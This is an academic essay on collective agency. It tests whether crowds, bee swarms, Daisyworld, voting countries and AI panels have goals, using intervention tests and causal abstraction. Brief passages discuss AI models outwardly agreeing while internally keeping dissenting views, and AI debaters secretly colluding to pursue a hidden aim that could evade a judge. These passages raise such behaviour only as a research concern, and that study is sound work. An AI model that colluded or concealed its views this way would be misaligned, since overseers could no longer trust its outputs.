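Discussion doesn't reliably improve a panel's judgments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares panels that decide by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by each model's stated confidence, and its title gives the main result. Agreement after a debate may also be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that models that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. A panel of such models might announce one view while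 most of its members encode another.

Some designers ask one model to speak for the rest. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a representative agent reads the other agents' responses and is instructed to reach a "single, coherent conclusion". This agent closely resembles Hobbes's spokesperson. If its conclusions were consistent from one question to the next, that consistency might come entirely from the representative. An experimenter could test this by using a different model as the representative, keeping the other agents and the record of earlier conclusions the same, and checking whether the new conclusions still fitted the old ones.

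## Intervention tests on crowds, colonies and ecosystems

Replacing a panel's representative while keeping everything else the same is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see how the rest responds. Interventions can reveal things that watching can't. Suppose a cat walks every evening to the corner of the kitchen where its food bowl stands. The cat may go there to eat, or it may just have a habit of going to that corner. Both explanations predict the same walk, so another hundred evenings of watching would favour neither. But if the owner moves the bowl into the hall and the cat goes there instead after a night or two, the habit can't explain the change.

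A stable pattern in a crowd or an ecosystem may look like the pursuit of a goal until someone interferes with it. To answer the objection that interpretivism counts too many groups as agents, the robustness reply therefore requires *counterfactual robustness*. This means that a group must keep pursuing its goal by other means when circumstances change.

### Agents, devices and a measure of goal-directedness

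The best methods for detecting goals without interventions show why they are needed. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. A *device* follows a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* chooses the outputs that best serve some goal in its environment, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts by thinking both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

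P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) / [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

In words, the system is probably an agent if the agent hypothesis made its behaviour much less surprising than the device hypothesis did.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis is that the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and what is in the square in front of it, and the agent hypothesis is that it is heading for one of the balloons. The results below are their figures converted into bits, so a lower number means the hypothesis gives a shorter description of the path.

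| Path | Bits if a device | Bits if an agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 26 | 54 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 99.9% |
| Slowly to the blue balloon | 121 | 104 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 | 8% |

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 were enough, but Orseau and colleagues' method still classified it as an agent, because few simple rules would have got it there. On another path the triangle followed the walls, and a rule for turning when there is a wall ahead described that path in fewer bits than a goal of avoiding walls. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that the method was tested only in small gridworlds. Whether it classifies something as an agent also depends on which rules and goals the observer considers, and how likely she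 thinks each of them is beforehand.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two categories with a score:

goal-directedness = average log P(choice, if pursuing the goal) − log P(choice, if guessing at random)

The first term uses whatever level of skill fits the behaviour best, so a clumsy system can still have a goal. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is −0.50 and the second is −0.69, so it scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1 per choice. The 0.28 is the one bit needed to record a random choice, minus the 0.72 bits needed when the goal predicts 80% of choices correctly.

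The score is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, such as yesterday's weather. It also tends to be lower for goals that are easier to reach. In one gridworld, a perfect player's score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the experimenters widened the target from one square to two, because more ways of playing would then succeed.

But the score depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the highest possible score when measured against its own actions. Dennett's lectern would then count as perfectly directed towards staying where it is. The score also covers only the situations the system actually meets. While the food bowl stays in the corner, "the cat wants to be in the corner" may score as well as "the cat wants food". MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation could separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this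 to future work.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents by how they would respond to interventions. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method could classify such a rock as an agent, because the method considers only what the system actually does.

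Their own mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing right then succeeds only 30% of the time and choosing left 70%. Before the change, a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from a clockwork mouse built to go right. Afterwards, the mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose left after enough trials, while the clockwork mouse will keep going right.

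A change in behaviour doesn't show that a system is an agent, because an intervention can affect the system directly. Colder ice might jam the clockwork so that the toy turns left. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a check, in which the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that moves only to get cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, but the toy's clockwork would still jam.

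Applied to a group, the test has four steps:

1. State what the group does, what outcome it supposedly wants, and how the first affects the second.
2. Change that effect for long enough that the group could find out.
3. See whether the group changes what it does so as to bring the outcome back.
4. Remove the effect altogether and see whether the group stops adjusting.

Step 2 is more specific than disturbing the group and waiting for it to recover. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every push, and a thermostat keeps a room warm through thousands of changes in the weather. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder.

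### A crowd that moves in circles

Gu and colleagues used video to measure the density and movement of the crowd at the San Fermín festival in Pamplona (*Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, 2025). When there were more than about four people per square metre, the crowd began to oscillate. Hundreds of people moved together in orbits, although nobody was directing them.

Nobody has to intend the movement either. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) describes a simulation that tracks each person's body and legs separately. When the simulated people lose their balance at a rate of once per second, regain it at half that rate, and shift slowly, at 0.2 metres per second, the crowd settles into the same kind of circling.

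If the crowd's supposed goal is to move in circles, step 1 of the test can't be carried out, because the action and the outcome are the same thing and there is no effect between them to change. A goal-directedness score is also meaningless in this case. An interpreter could instead suggest that the crowd circles to relieve the pressure on its members. To test that, an experimenter would have to put up rails that make circling increase the pressure. No one could safely do this to a real crowd, but in the simulation people move according to their balance and their neighbours. They don't keep track of whether circling relieves pressure, so they have no reason to switch to something else when it doesn't.

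In a real crowd, people crushed against the rails would push away or climb over them, and the pressure might fall. But each of them would be trying to save herself, so the member-level baseline predicts this. The stadium crowd shows the problem even more clearly. It passes the test through step 3 by turning to the south gate when the north one closes, but only because everyone in it wants to go home. Passing an intervention test therefore can't show that a goal belongs to a group unless the group's response differs from what we would expect from its members' goals. The test is better at excluding collectives like the traffic jam, in which nothing works to restore the wave after a controlled car has smoothed it out.

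### Reversing the daisies

Ecosystems are harder to exclude because some seem to restore what an intervention takes away. The scientist James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis held that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. Critics replied that organisms would need foresight to do this. According to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008), Lovelock invented the imaginary planet of that name to show that regulation can arise without planning.

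Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, worked out how the planet would behave. Only black and white daisies grow there. White daisies reflect 75% of the sunlight that falls on them, bare ground 50% and black daisies 25%. Both species grow best at 22.5 °C and not at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C:

growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − local temperature)²

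This rate is multiplied by the share of ground that is still bare, and the death rate is 0.3. When the sun is weak, black daisies do better because they are warmer than their surroundings. They spread, absorb more sunlight and warm the planet. When the sun is strong, white daisies do better and cool the planet.

The numbers of both species stop changing when growth balances deaths. The two share the same bare ground and the same death rate, so they must then be growing at the same rate, which means one is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. With Watson and Lovelock's settings, black daisies are 10 degrees warmer than white ones, so black daisies stay at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun, as long as both survive. At those temperatures the growth rate is about 0.92, so about a third of the ground (0.3 / 0.92) stays bare.

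In the model, the planet as a whole gets cooler when the sun gets brighter. Its temperature is about 26 °C when nearly all the daisies are black and about 19 °C when nearly all are white. Nothing in the model represents a target temperature, but an observer might well say that the planet wants to stay near 22.5 °C and is overcorrecting.

Watson and Lovelock then made almost exactly the change that the intervention test requires. They let white clouds form over the black daisies, so that these daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, because both species now had a cooling effect and the black ones, being warmer, coped better with the cold. But the black daisies kept regulating the temperature by themselves, now by spreading as the sun grew brighter instead of retreating. Daisyworld seems to have achieved its old goal by a new means, which a thermostat can't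 do.

The explanation is that daisies grow best at 22.5 °C and more slowly at temperatures above or below it. Daisies that cool the planet eventually push it so far below 22.5 °C that they stop spreading, and the cooling stops too. Daisies that warm the planet reach a similar balance above 22.5 °C, so there is a stable point whichever way the daisies affect the temperature.

Whether this counts as adapting depends on what we treat as the policy. If the policy is the growth curve, Daisyworld fails the test, because the daisies follow the same curve before and after, whereas the mouse on the ice learned a new policy. But someone who recorded only the sun's brightness and the area of black daisies would see the relation between them reverse, and could conclude that the policy had changed.

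Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the observer includes. MacDermott and colleagues make the related criticism that the observer must label some variables as *mechanisms*, the rules that determine how other variables behave, but the definition doesn't specify which ones. They show that the test classifies the same mouse as an agent in one version of a causal model but not in an equivalent one.

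An interpretivist can still ask whether the supposed goal predicts what happens after the intervention. If the planet wanted its daisies to be at 22.5 °C, we would expect it to return to that temperature, but it settles below it, where growth balances deaths. It isn't maximising the number of daisies either. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes that Daisyworld without white daisies still reaches lasting states, but not those with the most life or reproduction. The growth curve predicts where the planet will settle, and adding a desire makes the prediction worse. That is good reason to deny that Daisyworld has the goal, even if one could describe its policy as having changed.

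### How a swarm chooses a home

A honeybee swarm is a better candidate for having a collective goal. When part of a colony leaves its old nest, thousands of bees cluster together while a few hundred scouts look for a new one. For *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (1999) labelled and filmed bees during this search, and found that scouts discover possible sites in every direction. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) explain that returning scouts advertise a site by dancing, and dance longer for better sites. Longer dances lead more scouts to inspect the site, and those scouts then dance for it too. Eventually most of the dancing is for one site, and the swarm flies there.

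*Nest-site selection in honey bees* (Seeley and Buhrman, 2001) tested how well swarms follow the rule of examining several sites and taking the best. When the sites differ in quality, swarms usually choose the best one.

In this test, the swarm's action is moving to a particular site, and the outcome it supposedly wants is a good home. An experimenter can change how the action affects the outcome by making the best nest box worse and a mediocre one better while the scouts are still dancing.

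In a simplified model, half the scouts start by dancing for box A and half for box B, and scouts dance twice as long for A, the better box. If each new round of dancers divides in proportion to the dancing for each box, the ratio in favour of A doubles each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, at which point 89% of the dancers favour A. The experimenter then swaps the boxes' quality. Scouts now dance half as long for A as for B, so the ratio halves each round. The boxes are level after three rounds, and after six, 89% of the dancers favour B. If the experimenter had instead made the boxes equally good, the ratio would have stayed at 8:1, as step 4 requires.

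Each person in the stadium crowd looks for an open gate, but no scout in the swarm has to compare box A with box B. A scout who has seen only one box can do her part by dancing for the right length of time. Seeley and Buhrman describe the swarm as processing information about many sites in parallel, so that it can consider each of them in some depth without knowing every site in the area. An observer who knows only the quality of the boxes can usually predict where the swarm will go by assuming that it wants the best one. She could not make this prediction from what she knows about any single bee's preference between the boxes.

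She could also predict it from the rules for dancing and recruiting. These rules belong in the member-level baseline, and they predict more than the goal does. For example, they imply that the swarm will miss an improvement to box B if no scouts still visit it. List and his co-authors built a model of this kind because biologists knew in detail how the process worked but couldn't fully explain why it was so reliable. So the test gives good evidence that the swarm's behaviour is directed at finding a good home, but it doesn't show that we need to ascribe that goal to the swarm to explain its behaviour.

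### Which interventions are fair?

Kenton and colleagues require that the system be able to find out about the intervention. This is reasonable, since a firm can't respond to a change in demand it can't detect. But the requirement also lets people who think a collective is an agent excuse its failure to respond by saying it didn't detect the change. Someone could likewise claim that a lectern wants to be at the centre of the civilised world, and would move if it detected that the centre had shifted.

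To prevent this, the experimenter should say beforehand how the system could learn of the change and how long that would take. The mouse can learn from repeated trials, and the swarm can learn from scouts who go back to the boxes, but nobody has suggested how the lectern could learn anything. According to Seeley (2004), scouts sense when the choice is nearly complete and begin rousing the other bees for the flight. If the experimenter swaps the boxes after that, a failure to respond might show only that the change came too late.

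It is harder to say how much change a system must survive to count as an agent, because all regulation fails under some conditions. When Watson and Lovelock let only white daisies grow, the planet's state depended on its history as well as on the sun, so restoring the earlier brightness didn't always bring the daisies back. *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (2018) describes simulated microbes that all prefer the same temperature. Their collective effect corrects disturbances below that temperature but amplifies them above it. People also fail in unfamiliar circumstances, so if the test required success under all conditions, nothing would count as an agent.

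No particular number of successful adaptations seems to mark the boundary, so it is more informative to say which goal a system has and which changes it can handle in pursuing it. The swarm can handle a swap of two boxes, but probably not a parasite in the better box that its scouts can't detect. That failure wouldn't be a reason to deny that the swarm has its goal, just as food poisoning isn't a reason to deny that people want healthy meals.

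### Adaptation by designers, training and evolution

A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most programs trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). Such a program's policy is usually fixed once training ends, but retraining it in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

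This distinction matters for the bees because Seeley and Buhrman regard the swarm as something that natural selection has shaped to choose a home well. Suppose scouts dance longest for roomy cavities because colonies in them have usually survived the winter. If the climate changed and small cavities became safer, a living swarm would still choose roomy ones. Swarms would come to choose differently only over many generations, as bees that preferred small cavities left more descendants. By contrast, a living swarm does change its choice when someone changes which box is roomy. An interpreter should therefore credit the swarm with wanting a roomy cavity but be more careful about saying that it wants to survive the winter.

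In Daisyworld it is harder to separate the system from the process that shapes it, because daisies compete and die out on the planet itself. The white daisies disappeared after the clouds formed because the black ones outcompeted them. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that if daisies can mutate at random, natural selection can widen the range of conditions under which they regulate the temperature and can improve their response to disturbances over time. A defender of planetary agency could describe this selection as the way the planet learns.

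However, if adaptation through selection is enough for agency, the cheapness objection returns in a stronger form. Every beetle species, together with the selection acting on it, would form an agent, since the species would have evolved different habits if its habits had had different effects. An interpretivist can avoid this by testing only what a system does during its own existence, without redesigning, retraining or breeding it. The swarm choosing between two boxes still passes, but a program with a fixed policy passes only if that policy lets it learn about the change and respond while running.

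## A causal definition of collective agency

The intervention test on the bee swarm did not settle when we should ascribe a goal to a group as well as describing its members. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proposed a mathematical answer. Roughly, a group is a collective agent if we can replace a detailed model of its members with a simpler one containing a single rational decision-maker and still correctly predict what the group will do, even when someone intervenes on the members or their surroundings.

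This is close to interpretivism, since the only test is whether treating the group as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. The three authors don't claim that this is all there is to agency. They wanted a definition that could help detect a "super-agent" that several simple AI systems might form by accident, and that might have goals none of those systems has.

### Gases, cholesterol and causal abstraction

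A *causal model* consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. We represent an intervention by replacing one variable's rule and leaving the others alone. For example, a model of a room might include the rule that the lamp is lit when the switch is on. Removing the bulb replaces this rule with "the lamp is dark".

We can often model the same system in more or less detail. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give the example of a gas, which has about 10²² molecules per litre but which we usually describe by its temperature and pressure. To predict what heating will do, we could calculate how every molecule's motion changes and then work out the new temperature. We could also reason directly from the heating to the temperature. The simple model is a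 *causal abstraction* of the detailed one if these two routes always agree:

translation of (the result of an intervention in the detailed model) = the result of (the translated intervention) in the simple model

Total cholesterol fails this test. Some experiments found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, and HDL cholesterol, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no rule based only on the total can correctly predict both effects.

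*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) raises the question that matters most to interpretivists, which is whether a model of someone's beliefs, desires and intentions is a faithful abstraction of a model of their neurons. It also shows that Rubenstein and colleagues' definition can connect models that we would consider significantly different. The two routes may therefore agree too easily unless something limits how we translate.

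### Policies that respond to one another

Jørgensen and colleagues added agents to these models using *causal games*, a framework from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). In a causal game, some variables are decisions, which have no rule until an agent chooses one, called its policy. Each agent has a utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. We can then ask, for example, whether a tax would make a firm worse off in every *Nash equilibrium*, meaning every combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

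A *mechanised* game also includes a variable for each rule. For the mouse on the ice in the previous section, these variables represent how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually is and the mouse's policy. The policy depends on the other two. When there are several agents, their policies can also depend on one another, and the game may then have more than one solution. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. In the paper's version, one equilibrium is for both to go to the opera, and another is for both to go to the football. In a third, each chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3.

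Under Jørgensen and colleagues' main definition, a policy belongs to an agent with a certain utility if it is always a best response, meaning that however the other rules in the model change, the policy changes to give the highest expected utility available. The definition also allows other standards of rationality.

The objection that agency becomes too easy to ascribe applies immediately. Suppose we assign a rock a utility of zero whatever happens. Every policy then gives the highest utility available, so anything the rock does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable is an agent in this sense. Calling the rock an agent is consistent with anything it might do, so, as with Dennett's lectern, the ascription doesn't help us predict its behaviour.

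They therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that would act differently, given the same observations, under at least two settings of the other rules. The rock doesn't qualify because it stays the same size however wide the pipe is. But this definition doesn't require the utility to explain the change. The clockwork mouse whose mechanism jams when the ice gets colder has a policy that changes with the ice. Any change is a best response if the mouse's utility is constant, so the toy is a non-trivial agent under the definition as written.

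One could exclude the toy by requiring a utility that some of its possible policies would fail to maximise, so that the ascription could be wrong. The weak definition is still useful because anything that fails it also fails every stricter version, so it is better suited to showing that a group isn't an agent than to showing that it is.

### The actor and the critic

An *actor-critic* learner is a program that learns from rewards and has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on how accurate its predictions are. The actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part is trying to obtain the reward, but the program as a whole seems to be.

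Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and two states, 1 and 2. Action A leads to state 2 with probability 0.25, and action B leads there with probability 0.75. The program gets a reward with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2. An accurate critic will then predict:

- Action A: 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35
- Action B: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65

The actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the rewards in the two states, the critic's predictions also swap and the actor chooses A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the choices match for any probabilities, so a model with one reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the two-part model.

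Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent model in response to a puzzle about such programs' incentives, but hadn't shown why it was legitimate. If we draw a diagram in which only the critic is an agent, a standard method for reading incentives from diagrams implies that the program isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. That conclusion is wrong and could mislead someone checking whether the program was safe.

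The one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it can't represent tampering with the critic. If a programmer made the critic overrate action A, the actor would choose A even when B brought more reward. The abstraction only has to be right about interventions that we can translate into the simpler model, so this case doesn't count against it. We can therefore use "the program wants reward" to predict how the program will respond to changes in its environment, but not to internal damage.

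### Same utility, two agents

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make two agents into one. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with a simple game, which we can think of as two colleagues deciding whether to switch to a new file format. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Second colleague keeps old format | Second colleague switches |
|---|---|---|
| **First colleague keeps old format** | 1 | 0 |
| **First colleague switches** | 0 | 2 |

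If both colleagues switch, neither has a reason to change back. If both keep the old format, neither has a reason to switch alone, since the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in which each colleague makes a definite choice. A single agent deciding for both would always switch both. Both keeping the old format is possible in the game but not in the single-agent model, so the colleagues don't form a collective agent.

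Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm mistakes separate agents for a single agent when those agents share a utility, because it groups decisions by the utility they serve.

The colleagues would form one agent if they instead used what Jørgensen et al. call *first-mover rationality*, in which each chooses on the assumption that the other will respond. The first colleague reasons that if she switches, he will too, and they will get 2, but if she keeps the old format, he will too, and they will get 1. He reasons in the same way, so both switch. This requires each to be right about what the other wants.

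Suppose that two colleagues who reason in the first way happen to switch anyway. An observer could predict everything they do by treating them as one agent, but the definition still excludes them because they could have got stuck with the old format. The definition therefore requires more than successful prediction. The observer also has to know which other outcomes would have been stable, which is often hard to find out about a real group.

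### Fixed policies and missing information

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, Proposition 16, that can rule out a collective agent. It assumes that the simple model is a *strong* abstraction, which means that every setting of its rules corresponds to some intervention on the detailed system. It then has two conditions:

1. The members' policies are fixed, so changes to other rules in the model never alter them.
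2. The translation of the group's inputs is *injective*, meaning that two different sets of inputs never receive the same description in the simple model.

If both hold, the group is at most a trivial agent in the simple model. The proof relies on members with fixed policies always responding the same way to the same inputs. If the simple model preserves every difference between those inputs, the group's response to them can't change either.

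The second condition prevents the mistake that researchers made about cholesterol. Suppose ten ticket bots each charge a dollar less than the cheaper of two tickets offered by human sellers. In a calm market both people charge $50, so the bots charge $49. In a volatile market one person charges $30 and the other $70, so the bots charge $29. The bots follow the same rule in both markets. But if the simple model records only the average human price, which is $50 in both, it leaves out the lower price, which the bots respond to. The bots then look like an adaptive seller that has adopted a more aggressive policy in the volatile market.

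Leaving out an input can have the same effect, and the proposition as stated doesn't seem to prevent this. For example, the actor in an actor-critic program might see the critic's predictions and follow a fixed rule of taking the action with the highest one. If the simple model leaves out the predictions, the actor seems to change its policy whenever the rewards change, so it looks like a non-trivial agent. Injectivity covers only the inputs that the simple model represents, and here the model represents none. The proposition seems to need the further assumption that the simple model includes everything the members respond to.

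With that assumption, the result works well for the ticket bots and for simulated traffic in which drivers follow fixed braking rules. It does not apply to groups whose members change their policies, as people do. The stadium crowd is one such group, so an interpretivist needs another reason to deny that the crowd is an agent.

For some systems, it is also unclear what counts as changing a policy. A honeybee scout may follow one rule all her life: inspect a box and dance longer if it is good. If we treat what she sees in the box as an input, her policy is fixed, and the proposition implies that the swarm isn't a non-trivial agent in any simple model that preserves every scout's observations. But if we treat her inspection as learning, her policy changes when an experimenter swaps the boxes, and the proposition doesn't apply. We face the same choice with a language model whose weights are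 fixed after training but which can read about a change and act on it.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

The definition so far requires the two models to agree exactly, but few firms or governments behave exactly like one rational person. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) explains that this requirement can instead be turned into a measure of how far a simple model and its translation are from being a valid abstraction. Jørgensen and colleagues used an error measure of this kind to study voting.

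They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is her own country's pollution and *Q* is the total for all five countries. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. They measure how much she gains from pollution at home, how quickly its local costs grow and how much she minds pollution worldwide. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers *a* by different amounts for different citizens.

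The simple model replaces the citizens with five national decision-makers, whose utilities have the same form. When each country chooses its best response to the others, its pollution is

*q* = *α*/2 − *δQ*

Here *α* is the country's gain from pollution and *δ* is how much it minds worldwide pollution, both relative to its local costs. For two of the three voting systems, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated *δ* by observing each country under ten interventions that affected only other countries. They then used 1,000 simulated interventions to train a neural network to predict each country's *α* from the changes to its citizens' preferences, and tested the network on 500 new ones.

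The three voting systems were:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting:** Citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments gives them a reason to be honest. The country then chooses the level of pollution that maximises their total utility.
- **Median voting:** The country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for.
- **Random dictator:** The country picks a citizen at random and lets her preferences decide.

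The errors below are averaged over the test interventions and summed across the five countries. The baseline predicts that pollution will stay at its usual level despite the intervention.

| Voting system | Change in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

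At first sight, only the first two voting systems turn a country's citizens into something like a single agent. But Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that sacrifices realism for simplicity, and there are several reasons not to treat it as more than that.

The success of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting follows from the set-up. The country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and adding up utilities of the form *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*² gives another utility of the same form. The simple model is therefore exact in this case, as Jørgensen and colleagues say. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its result is more informative.

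The baseline is also very weak. It is the error someone would make by ignoring the intervention and predicting no change, which is much easier to beat than the member-level baseline. A rule that pollution falls as the average tax rises would probably beat it, even though the rule ascribes no attitudes to the country.

More importantly, treating the countries as agents rules out almost nothing in this model. Whatever the five countries do, there is a value of *α* for each that makes its behaviour rational:

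*α* = 2(*q* + *δQ*)

Suppose a country with *δ* = 0.4 pollutes 3 units out of a world total of 10. Then its *α* must be 2 × (3 + 4) = 14. If it had polluted 5 units out of 12, we would have concluded that its *α* was 19.6. Either way, it would count as having done exactly what it wanted. The predictions depend entirely on the network's ability to work out *α* from the citizens' preferences, and a network trained to predict pollution directly might do just as well without representing what countries want.

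The failure under a random dictator has a similar explanation. Nobody can predict from the taxes alone which citizens the countries will pick, so any model that relies on them would make large errors. An observer who knew which citizens the countries had picked could predict pollution exactly from those citizens' utilities. The large errors therefore don't show that a country has no goal.

A flexible enough translation can make almost any system fit almost any description. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted translations can map any neural network onto any algorithm. They also tested whether untrained language models with random settings implemented an algorithm for a simple language task. With a flexible translation, the models matched the algorithm perfectly under intervention. Requiring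 the translation to be linear avoids this problem, but a linear translation may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way.

Jørgensen and colleagues put few limits on how interventions can be translated, because they think the right limits depend on the case. That is reasonable, but it means an observer has to choose and defend the limits before she can use the definition to answer the objection that interpretivism attributes collective agency too easily. Otherwise someone could make a traffic jam look rational by translating each change in the drivers' behaviour into whatever change in the jam's supposed goals would explain it.

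A good limit for the countries would be to hold one country's preferences fixed while the preferences of citizens elsewhere change. If the country's *α* and *δ* stay the same, the equation predicts how it will respond to any change in worldwide pollution, and the prediction could be wrong. The ten interventions for each country were of this kind, but Jørgensen and colleagues used them to fit the model instead of testing it. Even a successful test would cover only one decision at a time. Each country votes on a single quantity, so the discursive dilemma, in which a group's answers to connected questions conflict, can't arise.

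### What an abstraction can add

A perfect abstraction always agrees with the detailed model, so it can never predict more accurately than a perfect model of the members. It can only make the same predictions with less computation or less information. This helps when nobody can simulate the members, or when doing so takes too long. We can also use a model with national agents to answer "How would country A react if country B cut its pollution?" without specifying how every citizen of B voted. These are good reasons to use the simpler model, and they fit the standard that an ascription must beat its available rivals. But they don't show that describing the group as an agent is better than using the same equations without attitudes.

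Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying their framework to groups of language-model agents, but they haven't tested it on any. For example, they propose applying it to debates in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the debaters secretly worked together, they might become a collective agent with some other aim, and a result like Proposition 16 could help rule this out. Using it would require showing that the debaters' policies were fixed and that the simple model kept everything the debaters responded to, which could include every word of the debate.

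The framework also describes policies already in equilibrium, but not how agents reach it. Agents that keep learning from one another may cycle and never settle.

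## Whether a group's inner workings must count

Most of the tests so far depend on what a group does and what it would do if someone intervened. We could also reduce the number of groups that count as agents by requiring the right kind of internal organisation. A traffic jam would then not be an agent, however well its movements fitted a goal ascribed to it. The best-known argument for such a requirement is about a single machine.

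### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block attacked the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. He imagined programmers listing every conversation people could type in an hour where one side makes only sensible remarks. To keep those remarks consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

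The machine only searches this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its next line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth line from one of them.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers would have thought of the pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*.

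Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant but needs no skill. Still, Block thought the machine's basic fault was that it only searches a list, not that it copies. It would be just as unintelligent if the same list had come into existence by accident, with no programmers to copy.

Block would call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do, even if they processed information very differently. He required only that the processing have some minimal "richness", and admitted that he couldn't say much about what this was.

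A group could work in the same way. Suppose the founders of a charity fill a binder with a sensible reply to every series of letters the charity could receive. After the founders die, clerks who can't read the language match each series to its entry and copy out the reply. People who wrote to the charity would find it thoughtful, and could predict its replies by ascribing beliefs to it. If Block is right, the charity would still have no beliefs.

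### What an interpretivist can answer

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block arbitrarily assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

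Responding to an earlier version of the paper at a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested an amendment requiring an intelligent system to respond sensibly without letting the amount of searching explode like this. Block replied that this concedes his main point, since it is a condition on how the system works inside. He also thought the condition was hard to get right. Some version of his machine might pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to hold a conversation. But requiring a system to avoid the explosion altogether might rule out people, because our brains may only postpone it too.

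An interpretivist can also answer without adding a condition, by using Dennett's point that behaviour as varied as a person's requires a sophisticated internal organisation. A system that handles ten percent more inputs tends to need a design many times more complex. So anything compact that copes with as many situations as a person does must have some efficient way of representing them. The criterion would still count Block's machine as a believer if it existed, which many people will find absurd, but it wouldn't misclassify anything that anyone could actually build.

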